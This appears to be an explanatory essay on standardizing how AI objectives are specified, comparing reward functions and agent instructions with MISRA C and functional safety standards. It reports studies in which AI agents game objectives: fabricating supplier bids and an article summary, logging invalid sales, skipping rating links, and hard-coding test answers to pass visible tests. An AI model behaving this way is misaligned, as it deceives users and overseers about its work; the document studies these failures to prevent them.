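# Can Guidance for Specifying AI Objectives Be Standardized and Spread to Developers Worldwide?

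## What specifying an AI system's objectives means, and what safety standards are

An objective specification is a statement of what an AI system should achieve and within what limits. The person or organisation that puts an autonomous system to use, called its deployer, has to supply one, whether the system is a warehouse robot, a program that writes software or an agent that answers customers. "Agent" here means an AI system that takes actions, such as running a command or making a payment, as well as producing text. Deployers often build on another company's model. They have little shared guidance on how to write these specifications, so most work out their own method.

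Engineers who program cars, aircraft and industrial plant have faced a similar difficulty since the 1980s. Their programs could injure people, many programmers were writing them, and the same faults (errors in a product that can make it fail) kept coming back. Their industries responded by writing standards. Whether standards could also work for AI objectives is an open question. It depends on whether experts can write guidance that makes specifications better, and whether that guidance can spread to developers in every country. The spread of a practice from the people who devised it to those who could use it is called diffusion.

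This already involves many people. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% were using coding agents at work at least weekly in mid-2026, and 68% daily. Adoption is less even across business as a whole. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

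Programming is also the best place to see how people write specifications, because open-source programmers publish theirs. An agent context file is a text file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that gives a coding agent standing instructions for a project. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, searched 10,000 mature projects and found such files in 466 (4.7%). *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a later census of 22,854 popular projects, 26.3% of which had agent instructions. The samples differ, so the two figures do not give a growth rate, but such files have almost certainly become more common.

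The contents of the files vary widely, and Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found no established structure. Some passages are plain descriptions ("This project uses the Linux Kernel Style Guideline"), some are commands or prohibitions, and others add a reason or a condition. Fifty of the main headings concerned coding conventions and six concerned security. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes a bioinformatics library whose entire file is 21 lines long, and finds that official advice on writing such files is limited. A common template was still a subject of research in November 2026, for example in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), which draws on 1,000 code repositories.

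### An invented example: the complaints agent

Suppose an online shop deploys an agent to answer complaints. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, writes a reply, and can issue a refund. The owner gives it one objective, to close as many complaints as possible.

The owner wants customers to leave satisfied and wants to keep the money when a customer has no claim to it, but the instruction includes neither goal. An agent could satisfy it by refunding everyone who writes in, or by marking complaints as closed whenever a customer takes more than an hour to reply. Either would be specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its author did not intend. When a system exploits the score used to train it, the usual term is reward hacking. The instruction also lacks any constraint, which is a limit the system must respect even when breaking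 it would help achieve the objective. An example would be "Never close a complaint that the customer still disputes."

Real objectives can be nearly as short. In *Project Vend*, a trial by Anthropic, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions began with the task of generating profits by stocking popular products. They also included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, which rules out very little.

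Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that trial, also runs a simulation of the vending business. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 over a simulated year, but it also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The ignored complaints are uncomfortably similar to the example of the invented shop, though this is a trade-press account of one simulation.

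### Four forms of objective specification

An AI system's objectives take four main forms: a reward function, plain-language instructions, a policy document and a set of permissions. These forms have different authors and take effect at different times.

A reward function is a formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, so that the system learns to raise the score. Whoever trains the system writes it, which usually means a model maker or a robotics team, and it has done its work before the system meets a customer. Suppose, though, that the shop trained its own agent and scored it by

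R = c − 0.01m

where c is the number of complaints closed and m is the sum refunded in euros. Closing a complaint with a €99 refund adds 1 and costs 0.99, so the score still rises. The agent would learn to buy off any complaint for less than €100 if it found no cheaper way to close it, justified or not. Nobody at the shop would have written that rule down. It follows from the choice of 0.01.

Plain-language instructions take effect each time the model receives them. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes the user prompt from the system prompt, which sets the model's role, constraints and response format and is sent with every request. Instructions can also come from an agent context file, which adds a project's own rules, and from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Which instructions belong in each place depends on who writes there. *Harness-IF* (2026),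 a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, allows a rule on naming branches (parallel versions of the code) to appear in a project file or a system prompt but not in a tool's technical description, because the person who writes tool descriptions would have no reason to include it.

Much of this text comes from the agent's maker. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) captured what coding agents send to a model when the user types 21 characters. The latest versions sent between 29,387 characters (OpenCode) and 124,873 (Qwen Code). Tool definitions, which also carry instructions about behaviour, made up 77.4% of the text in Claude Code's request. A deployer who writes a paragraph of instructions is therefore adding it to a long document that someone else wrote.

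Policy documents state general rules, and both model makers and deployers write them. A model maker's document covers all uses of its models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out what *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes as a chain of command: the model maker's baseline rules come first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Makers train their models to give some instructions priority over others, so a document like this takes effect partly through training and partly while the model is in use. A deployer's policy, such as a shop's refund terms, has no effect on the agent until someone copies it into the instructions or lets the agent look it up.

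Instructions can also conflict with policy. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support desk where the operator's instructions forbid the agent to tell customers that a refund was denied and require it to say that the request is with Finance. The refund policy rules out the refund, and nobody has sent Finance anything. The benchmark scores following the instruction as the wrong answer.

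Permissions determine what the agent can do, including which accounts it can open, which tools it can call, and how much it can spend. The deployer's engineers or administrators set them, and they apply when the agent tries to act. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent in the role of first-line support was authorized to refund up to $500. When a customer was due $899, it opened a ticket for a billing administrator. Permissions are the firmest of the four forms when ordinary software enforces them, because the limit then does not depend on how the model interprets a sentence. However, they do not restrict what the agent says. In a task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the agent has no tool for issuing a goodwill credit, but it could still wrongly tell the customer that the credit has gone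 through.

### Two kinds of software standard

A coding standard is a list of rules for how programmers may write code. The leading example is MISRA C, which covers the programming language C. Its publisher, MISRA, a collaboration between industry and academia, describes it as the de facto standard where safety, security and code quality matter.

The rules exist because C lets programmers write code whose behavior the language does not define. *The MISRA C Coding Standard* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) gives the example of a program that shifts a 32-bit number left by 32 places. The result can be zero, as one would expect, or the original number, because Intel processors from the 286 onward keep only the last five bits of the shift count, which turns 32 into 0. The definition of C permits either result, or anything else. MISRA C bans critical cases of this kind and features that programmers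 easily misuse, leaving a smaller, safer part of the language.

A violation is a place where code breaks a rule, whether or not harm follows. For many rules, a developer with a good reason can obtain a deviation, which is a documented and approved exception. MISRA C labels each rule as decidable or undecidable. A rule is decidable if a program can in principle always determine whether code breaks it. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* date the first edition of MISRA C to 1998 and the current one to March 2025.

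A functional safety standard covers the whole life cycle of a system whose failure could injure people. IEC (2004), a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains the method with a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. Engineers first carry out a hazard analysis to identify what could hurt the person who cleans the blade. They might find that once the cover is 5 mm open, the motor has to cut out and a brake has to stop the blade within one second. They then use a risk assessment to decide how certain that response needs to be, given how bad the injury would be and how often someone lifts the cover. The result is an integrity level, a grade that sets how much rigour the safety function needs. Design starts after that, and the standard's requirements continue through operation, maintenance, modification and disposal.

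The guide describes IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The first edition appeared in 1998, and the second, IEC (2010), is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its first edition, ISO (2011), applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and its second, ISO (2018), applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

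Aviation has its own, older series of standards for airborne software, called DO-178. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first version to 1981 and the current one, DO-178C, to 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as one acceptable way to show that aircraft software meets the law, "but not the only means".

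The two kinds of standard work together. As Bagnara and colleagues point out, IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C all require or recommend that programmers use only a restricted subset of their language, and MISRA C defines one. Guidance for AI objectives could take either form. Something like a coding standard could require every instruction to maximise a number to include at least one constraint, while something like IEC 61508 could require developers to work out who could lose money, and how, before giving an agent a payment tool.

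### Where the analogy holds and where it may fail

AI deployers resemble C programmers most in their working conditions. C programmers kept making the same limited set of mistakes, experienced people could write rules against them, and one set of rules served many firms. MISRA reports that a document written for carmakers was also used in rail, aerospace, military and medical work. AI deployers are also numerous, and they write similar instructions. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues quote one project's rule, "Never commit directly to the main branch", which would make sense in many others. It is less certain that deployers' mistakes recur as regularly as those of C programmers, which matters because a rule is only worth writing against an error that recurs.

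The first weak point is that, unlike C, a learned model has no written definition. C's definition has gaps too, as the shifted number shows, but the ISO standard lists them in an annex, so MISRA knew which problems its C rules should target. The standard for C++, a related language, has no such annex. Bagnara and colleagues recount that the UK Ministry of Defence funded work to compile an equivalent list before MISRA published its C++ rules in 2008. A missing list can therefore be compiled if someone funds the work. But anyone compiling one for a language model would have no written definition to search. They would have to find the gaps by experiment and check them again whenever a new model came out.

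A deeper difficulty is that a model interprets instructions in light of its training and everything else in its context, whereas a program executes its code as written, even when the code is wrong. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. They warn that a regulator can control the text without controlling the behaviour. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 6,541 sets of changes by coding agents against the context files in force. The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed. Even a well-written rule for writing instructions could therefore produce instructions that have no effect.

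Interpretation is also useful, because a sensible reader can fill in what the author left out. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a coding agent. Claude Code built the agent, which then built another from the same text, and both met the specification. A C compiler could not work from so little detail. The complaints agent might well understand that its owner does not want to refund everybody, but the owner cannot count on it.

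Safety standards also differ in what they count as a failure. ISO limits ISO 26262 to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. A shop's complaints agent that closes every case by paying is doing its job as written, so the fault is in the specification and is not a malfunction. IEC 61508 is closer to covering this case. In its guide to the standard, IEC lists incorrect specifications first among the causes of dangerous failure and allows engineers to use the standard where the loss would be economic. But IEC also says there that the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people who set out to damage a system's safety. That gap matters here because the shop's agent takes its input from strangers, some of whom will seek refunds they are not owed.

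## Find the specification errors that guidance has to prevent

People writing guidance for AI objectives have to build a list of errors from evidence, because they have no ready-made list like the one MISRA C started from. Some of that evidence comes from studies of how people write reward functions in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trying actions and collecting reward. The rest comes from tests of agents built on language models and from the instructions that programmers publish. This work shows which errors people keep making, but it shows less about how much damage each one does, because nearly all of it concerns simulations, laboratory tasks and open-source projects.

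### Wrong weights

A reward function usually adds up several quantities, each multiplied by a number called its weight. The weights determine how much of one quantity the system will give up for another. The 0.01 in the shop's formula was a weight, and it made any refund under €100 worth paying.

Weights have gone badly wrong even in autonomous driving, where one would expect care. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them in detail, usually by writing to their authors. They also devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. Four of the checks each prove a fault if the reward function fails them, while failing any of the others is a warning. A designer can run several of the checks with pencil and paper before training anything.

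The simplest check is whether a reward function scores a car that crashes halfway to its destination below a car that never leaves its parking space, since nobody would dispute that the crash is worse. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher. A car that earns points for progress has collected half a trip's worth by the time it crashes, and a small penalty for crashing does not cancel them.

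A harder check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Under an invented formula that gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 per crash, a parked car scores 0, and so does a car that averages one crash per 100 km. A car that crashes any less often scores better by driving than by staying parked. The break-even distance per crash is always the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, so a designer who would accept one crash per million kilometres would have to raise this formula's penalty to 1,000,000.

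Knox and colleagues calculated this rate for the same nine reward functions and compared it with the records of American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less. The figure for drunk teenagers is rough, but it could be far off without changing the conclusion.

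Designers can reply that a car crashes constantly early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a system that already drives tolerably, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to write down how bad a crash is separately from how large a penalty helps the car learn at a given stage. The papers had merged these two numbers.

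Weights are also misleading when two terms count the same thing. Knox and colleagues give the example of penalizing both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties apply to a dented bumper, but only the collision penalty covers an injured pedestrian, and only the repair penalty covers wear from rough driving.

The break-even calculation also applies to the complaints agent. Suppose the shop gives 1 point for a complaint closed correctly, takes away 9 for one closed wrongly, and gives nothing for passing the complaint to staff. Nine right answers then offset one wrong one, so the agent scores better by deciding for itself whenever it is more than 90% likely to be right. The owner may think one mistake in ten is fine for a €5 voucher but far too many for a €900 laptop. A rule could require the owner to calculate and approve this threshold, but no rule could determine which threshold the owner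 should accept.

### Scoring the method instead of the result

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. Designers add these rewards, a practice known as reward shaping, because the reward for arriving comes too late for the system to learn much from it. But good driving sometimes requires the opposite behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

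The classic failure is an agent that earns points for progress and drives in circles to collect them again and again. There is a safe way to give the same hint. The designer assigns each situation s a value Φ(s), for instance higher values closer to the destination, and pays a bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring γ, the car loses as much bonus leaving a good position as it gained entering it, so driving in a full circle earns no net bonus. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that in tasks with no fixed end, such a bonus leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, provided that the behaviours start from the same situations. Eight of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail used shaping, but none separated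 the hints from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

Beginners make a similar mistake. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed videos of a robot at work to 15 people, most of whom had no training in AI, and asked them to write objectives that would produce the same behaviour. Each person did this for three tasks, writing each objective once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a table of points. They got only 18% of the goals right, against 47% of the point tables, even though most found goals easier to write.

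The most frequent error was to include a fact in the goal that was true only partway through the video. For example, people wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, which was a step in the task, although the robot had put it down by the end. Rani and colleagues then marked in the videos which facts stopped being true, and the share of correct goals rose to 73%. That figure comes from only five new participants, but it suggests that fairly little help can prevent the error.

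Rani and colleagues had also expected people to leave out too much, but people more often put in too much. The researchers call this overspecification, meaning that the objective works but is longer than it needs to be. Overspecification is usually less dangerous than underspecification. It may rule out a good solution, whereas an underspecified objective leaves the system free to choose behaviour that its author never considered. However, the experiment gave people little chance to forget anything, because each task involved only six or seven facts and the screen listed all of them.

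Experts and beginners made much the same mistake in different notations, so it is one of the best candidates for a general rule. The rule might require authors to state the result they want and to list any rewarded step separately, with a reason. Reviewers would still disagree about some cases. Knox and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as shaping is subjective, and they classed two more papers as doubtful.

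### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers write a reward function, train a system on it, watch what happens and adjust the numbers. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reported the same of 92% of the 24 experts surveyed. The paper examined whether this method produces reward functions that suit only the learning algorithm the designer used.

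The test used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this world consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such functions with the same algorithm under different settings. A function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. When they changed how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards, for example, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm also affected results drastically. One function kept the agent fed for 232,055 steps over the whole of training with an algorithm called DDQN,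 but for only 107 steps with another called A2C.

They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% submitted a reward function that expressed the task correctly, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried and discarded a function that did much better under at least one standard algorithm.

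The main cause was a misunderstanding of how the algorithm uses the numbers. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds the numbers up over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. Under these rewards, the agent's best strategy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because it keeps collecting 0.3 there, whereas looking for food risks becoming thirsty and losing a point at every step on the way back.

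The study used a single task, which was artificial and easy. The agents could have learned from the true objective alone, which gave 1 point for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added hints. People would probably do no better on a harder problem. Deployers probably make a similar mistake with plain-language instructions, adjusting them until the current model behaves as intended and then leaving them unchanged when the model changes. Booth and colleagues did not test this.

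One remedy is to compare the formula with somebody's actual preferences before training. Muslimani and colleagues do this with a measure they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some possible outcomes, the formula ranks the same outcomes by score, and the coefficient counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order. If there are no ties,

coefficient = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

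where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the exact reverse.

In the driving example, a safe trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the formula on one pair out of six, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A developer can use that disagreement to find the number that needs changing.

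Muslimani and colleagues gave the measure to 11 practitioners who had to choose between reward functions for the same food-and-water grid. Their rate of choosing functions that worked rose by 41%, and the effort they reported fell by a factor of 1.5, compared with seeing the functions alone. Nine of the 11 preferred having the measure. The sample is tiny, and choosing a function is easier than writing one. Still, the study is rare evidence that a low-effort procedure helps trained people avoid a specification error, and the procedure is simple enough for a standard to require.

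Another possible remedy is to have a language model write the reward functions. The model writes several as code, a learning system trains on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study, compares six methods of this kind under matched conditions. The functions vary greatly in quality. In one round, a model wrote eight functions for a button-pressing task, and the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Only four of the 30 refinements tested in the study clearly helped.

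Automatic search does raise scores, and reward functions written by language models typically far outperform handwritten ones. But when two of the study's authors watched the resulting behaviours, many of the high-scoring ones looked bad. Nine of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted behaviours, hopping while facing backwards and rocking on the spot, scored about as well, so the learning algorithm was not the cause. A simulated robot that did well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

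There were only two raters, and across all the tasks they agreed less on what looked natural than on whether the task was complete. For the humanoid they were almost unanimous, with 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings at zero. The failure of the robot that crushed an arm is clear without a larger panel. Automation saves the designer from choosing weights, but somebody still has to write the score used to choose the winning reward function, and that score can have all the same faults.

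### Loopholes

A language model agent can find gaps in an objective without further training, by reading its instructions and exploring its environment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often such specification gaming happens in eight settings.

In one setting, which is close to the invented shop, a customer service agent has to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers compared how often it left out the link for a friendly customer and for an abusive one. In another setting, a sales agent cannot reach its quota with valid sales, but it could log several invalid ones from its inbox. A data-entry agent finds that the file describing one of its tasks is empty, and knows that the program checking its work checks only the answer's format. Some agents invented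 a summary of an article that did not exist. Two settings involve programming problems in which one of the tests expects a wrong answer.

All the frontier models in the study gamed the objective in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since succeeded all of these, so knowing what raises the rate is more useful than knowing the ranking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason at length. The training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The rise was much steeper in the coding settings (301% on average) than elsewhere (43%), perhaps because so much of the training consists of coding problems. Allowing a model more reasoning also raised the rate, but only weakly, and for three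 of the six models the margins of error overlapped.

Guidance writers can learn as much from the settings as from the rates, because each setting contains a mistake that a deployer could easily make. The customer service agent controls who rates it, and the sales agent has a target it cannot honestly meet. The data-entry agent faces a check that covers less than the task requires, and the programming problems contain a check that is wrong.

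Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two repairs. The first gave the agent a permitted way out of an impossible task. In data entry, an instruction to skip any task it could not complete brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. This worked less well in the programming settings. The second repair named the exploit and forbade it, which nearly eliminated invalid sales but again helped less with programming. It also requires whoever writes the instructions to know the exploit in advance, as the researchers point out, and in real use they often will not. A way out can be provided without knowing the exploit, so a general rule could require one. The complaints agent, for instance, should have somewhere to send a complaint when the order record is missing.

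When a programming task is too long for anyone to read all the work, tests have to stand in for the objective. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave coding agents 30 such tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, which covered one feature at a time and which the agent could run as often as it liked. A hidden set of tests combined the features, as real users would, without requiring anything beyond the specification. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

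The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of model, but their scores on the hidden tests varied. The gap between visible and hidden scores was wider for weaker models and for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

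One case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. An agent worked out the correct output for every visible test in advance and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked them up, and it passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

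Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Far more often, the agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Calling that reward hacking is a stretch, since a programmer who ran out of time might hand in the same thing, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests in that case. Their gap in pass rates mostly measures unfinished work, which stronger models are better at finishing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how readily a model takes a shortcut in plain view. This difference probably explains why stronger models had smaller gaps in the study by Zhao and colleagues, while reasoning training increased gaming in the other.

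Adding better tests gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler. The hidden tests revealed the gap in every case. The shop could run a similar check by asking a sample of customers, a week later, whether their complaint was really resolved, and keeping the answers out of the agent's score.

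### Omissions

Omissions are harder to study than the errors in what people wrote, discussed so far, but researchers can at least count which topics appear in context files for coding agents. *Agent READMEs* covers 2,303 of these files from 1,925 projects. For its figures on content, two people labelled a sample of 332 files by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. Instructions about testing appeared in 75.9% of the sample, details of how to write the code in 70.8%, and the structure of the software in 68.1%. Security appeared in only 14.8%, or about 49 files, and performance in 14.5%. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they counted headings.

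These percentages are not error rates, because a program that draws charts on the user's own computer may not need a section on security, and a model may write reasonably safe code without one. None of the 16 categories is reserved for limits on what the agent may do, such as which files it must not delete or when it has to stop and ask. The nearest category, on the agent's role and behaviour, applied to 24.1% of the files. The count therefore shows that developers write mostly about getting the work done, but it doesn't show how many of them set limits.

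Context files also tend to grow. Developers later changed about 60% or more of them. A typical change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while typical deletions across all file types came to fewer than 15. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions, and the researchers assigned only 19 labels for removing them. Most of this growth is probably sensible, since developers write rules in response to problems they meet. But the files therefore reflect problems a project has already had, and old rules may stay after the reasons for them have gone.

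Reward functions have the same weakness. Knox and colleagues point out that a formula with a term for progress and none for passenger comfort does not penalize discomfort, however hard the car brakes and swerves. The reward for the robot that crushed an arm did not adequately account for force. The laboratory studies are also worse at measuring omissions than other errors, because the researcher has to decide in advance what a complete list would include.

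### What a rule can catch

A reviewer can find some of these errors just by reading the specification. Even without knowing anything about the shop, the reviewer can see that the agent reports its own success, that it has nowhere to send a complaint it cannot resolve, or that nobody has worked out a break-even rate. A reviewer can also see when part of the specification is missing. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely thoroughly described the reward, the discounting, the conditions for ending a trip and the length of a time step. Rules against such faults would resemble those of MISRA C and are the natural place to start.

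Reviewers can find other errors only by comparing the specification with the world. From the formula alone, they could not tell whether one wrong closure in ten is acceptable, or that some customers claim twice for the same parcel. A rule can require a procedure for finding such information, as IEC 61508 does with its hazard analysis, even though it cannot supply the information itself.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents one such procedure for robots. A designer's formula works in the situations the designer has tried, but many different formulas would have worked equally well there. A program tracks these alternatives and searches for a new situation that would reveal most about which one the designer intends. It shows the designer that situation, and the designer revises the formula. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen situations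 faster than waiting for failures to turn up. The method needs a simulator and can find only the kinds of situation the simulator contains.

A shop owner could do a rough version of this by hand in an afternoon, by going through a few dozen old complaints and looking for those where two reasonable readings of the instructions give different answers, such as a complaint about a parcel that arrived late but intact. The owner would have to do this personally, because an outside expert would not know which answer was right.

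| Error | In the complaints agent | What a rule can catch | What takes knowledge of the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Closing a complaint earns 1 point and each refunded euro costs 0.01, so an unjustified €99 refund still pays | No stated break-even rate | What rate of mistakes is acceptable |
| Rewarding a step | The agent earns a point for each apology and sends five | A scored item that is not a result | Which results customers care about |
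| Tuning to one set-up | The owner adjusts the wording until one model behaves, then switches models | No test record for the current model | Which complaints make a good test |
| Weak or self-reported check | A complaint counts as closed when the agent marks it closed | No measure outside the agent's control | Which shortcuts are available |
| No permitted way to fail | The agent must settle every complaint, including those with no order record | No instruction for a task it cannot complete | Who should take over |
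| Omission | The instructions say nothing about customers who claim twice | An empty heading in a required checklist | Any risk that the checklist does not cover |

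## Write rules that different people will apply in the same way

A rule against any of these errors is useful only if two reviewers who apply it to the same specification reach the same verdict. MISRA has worked on this problem for the C programming language since the 1990s. Its early editions contained many mistakes, and anyone drafting rules for AI objectives can learn from them and from the corrections.

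### The parts of a MISRA C guideline

Rule 15.6 of MISRA C requires programmers to put the body of every loop and every `if` inside braces. This code breaks it:

```c
if (approved);
    pay_refund();
```

The programmer meant to pay only approved refunds, but the semicolon on the first line ends the `if` statement, so the program pays every refund. The indentation of the second line hides the mistake. A programmer who follows the rule writes `if (approved) { pay_refund(); }`.

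The rule exists because stray semicolons and misleading indentation cause programmers to misjudge which lines belong to a condition, according to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 15.6*. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI) describes a 2014 case in which Apple's security code contained an extra line, "goto fail", indented as if it belonged to the `if` above it. The program always jumped at that point, so it never verified the digital signature. Braces would probably have prevented the bug.

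Each guideline carries several labels, which MISRA (2020) defines. A guideline is a "rule" if the code alone is enough to determine whether a program complies, as with Rule 15.6. Compliance with a "directive" also depends on something outside the code, such as a design document. One directive is, roughly, not to trust values from external sources. Somebody has to tell a checking tool which values those are, and MISRA warns that different tools will sometimes interpret a directive differently.

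The next label sets how binding the guideline is. Programmers may never violate a mandatory guideline, and may violate a required one only with a deviation. They should follow an advisory guideline as far as is practical, and need only note where they have not. Rule 15.6 is required and uses the word "shall". Rule 15.1 is advisory, and MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 15.1* states that the `goto` statement "should not be used". A project can make a guideline stricter at the start, but it cannot downgrade a required one.

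Rule 15.6 is also decidable, since a tool only has to look for the braces. Rule 9.1, which forbids reading a local variable before the program has given it a value, is undecidable. MISRA gives the example of a function that passes a variable with no value yet to a second function, in another file, and then reads it. Whether this breaks the rule depends on what the second function does when it runs. No tool can work that out for every program, so sometimes a tool can report only a possible violation. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (Bagnara, Barr and Hill, 2020) counts 40 undecidable guidelines out of 173, so most of MISRA C avoids the problem.

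A cruder test may be a better response to an undecidable rule than a cleverer tool. A clever tool might trace a variable through several nested loops and prove that the program never reads it before it has been set. But Bagnara and colleagues point out that a human reviewer then has to confirm the result, and if that takes more than a minute per variable, the code follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. They prefer a test like the one Java compilers use, which rejects some safe code too, so programmers have to write code whose safety is easy to see.

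The shop could likewise replace "Do not refund dishonest customers", which nobody can check against the records, with a rule that ordinary software can check, such as "Do not refund the same item twice".

Each MISRA C guideline has a headline followed by an explanation, which can run to several pages and includes the rationale, any exceptions, and examples of compliant and non-compliant code. Rule 15.6, for example, makes an exception for an `if` that directly follows an `else`. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) argues that programmers who know the reason for a guideline misread it less often and make better decisions about when to depart from it.

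### Why a standard needs deviations

Sometimes it is right to break a rule. MISRA C advises against converting a whole number into a memory address, but engineers often have to do this to reach hardware that sits at a fixed address. Without a procedure for exceptions, they could ignore the rule, which would make the next one easier to ignore, or they could obey it blindly and write worse code to satisfy the checker. Bagnara and colleagues therefore read each guideline as a warning. A programmer may do what it warns against if doing so is necessary and safe, and if a colleague can quickly see that it is both.

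The programmer uses a deviation record to convince the colleague. The record identifies the guideline, the circumstances, the reason, the technical background and any precautions, and it lets a reviewer find every place in the code where the exception applies. MISRA prints a sample record from a vehicle project in which obeying a rule about arithmetic made the compiler use a multiplication routine that could take 100 processor cycles instead of one. The delay put the vehicle's emissions target at risk, with more than $10 million at stake.

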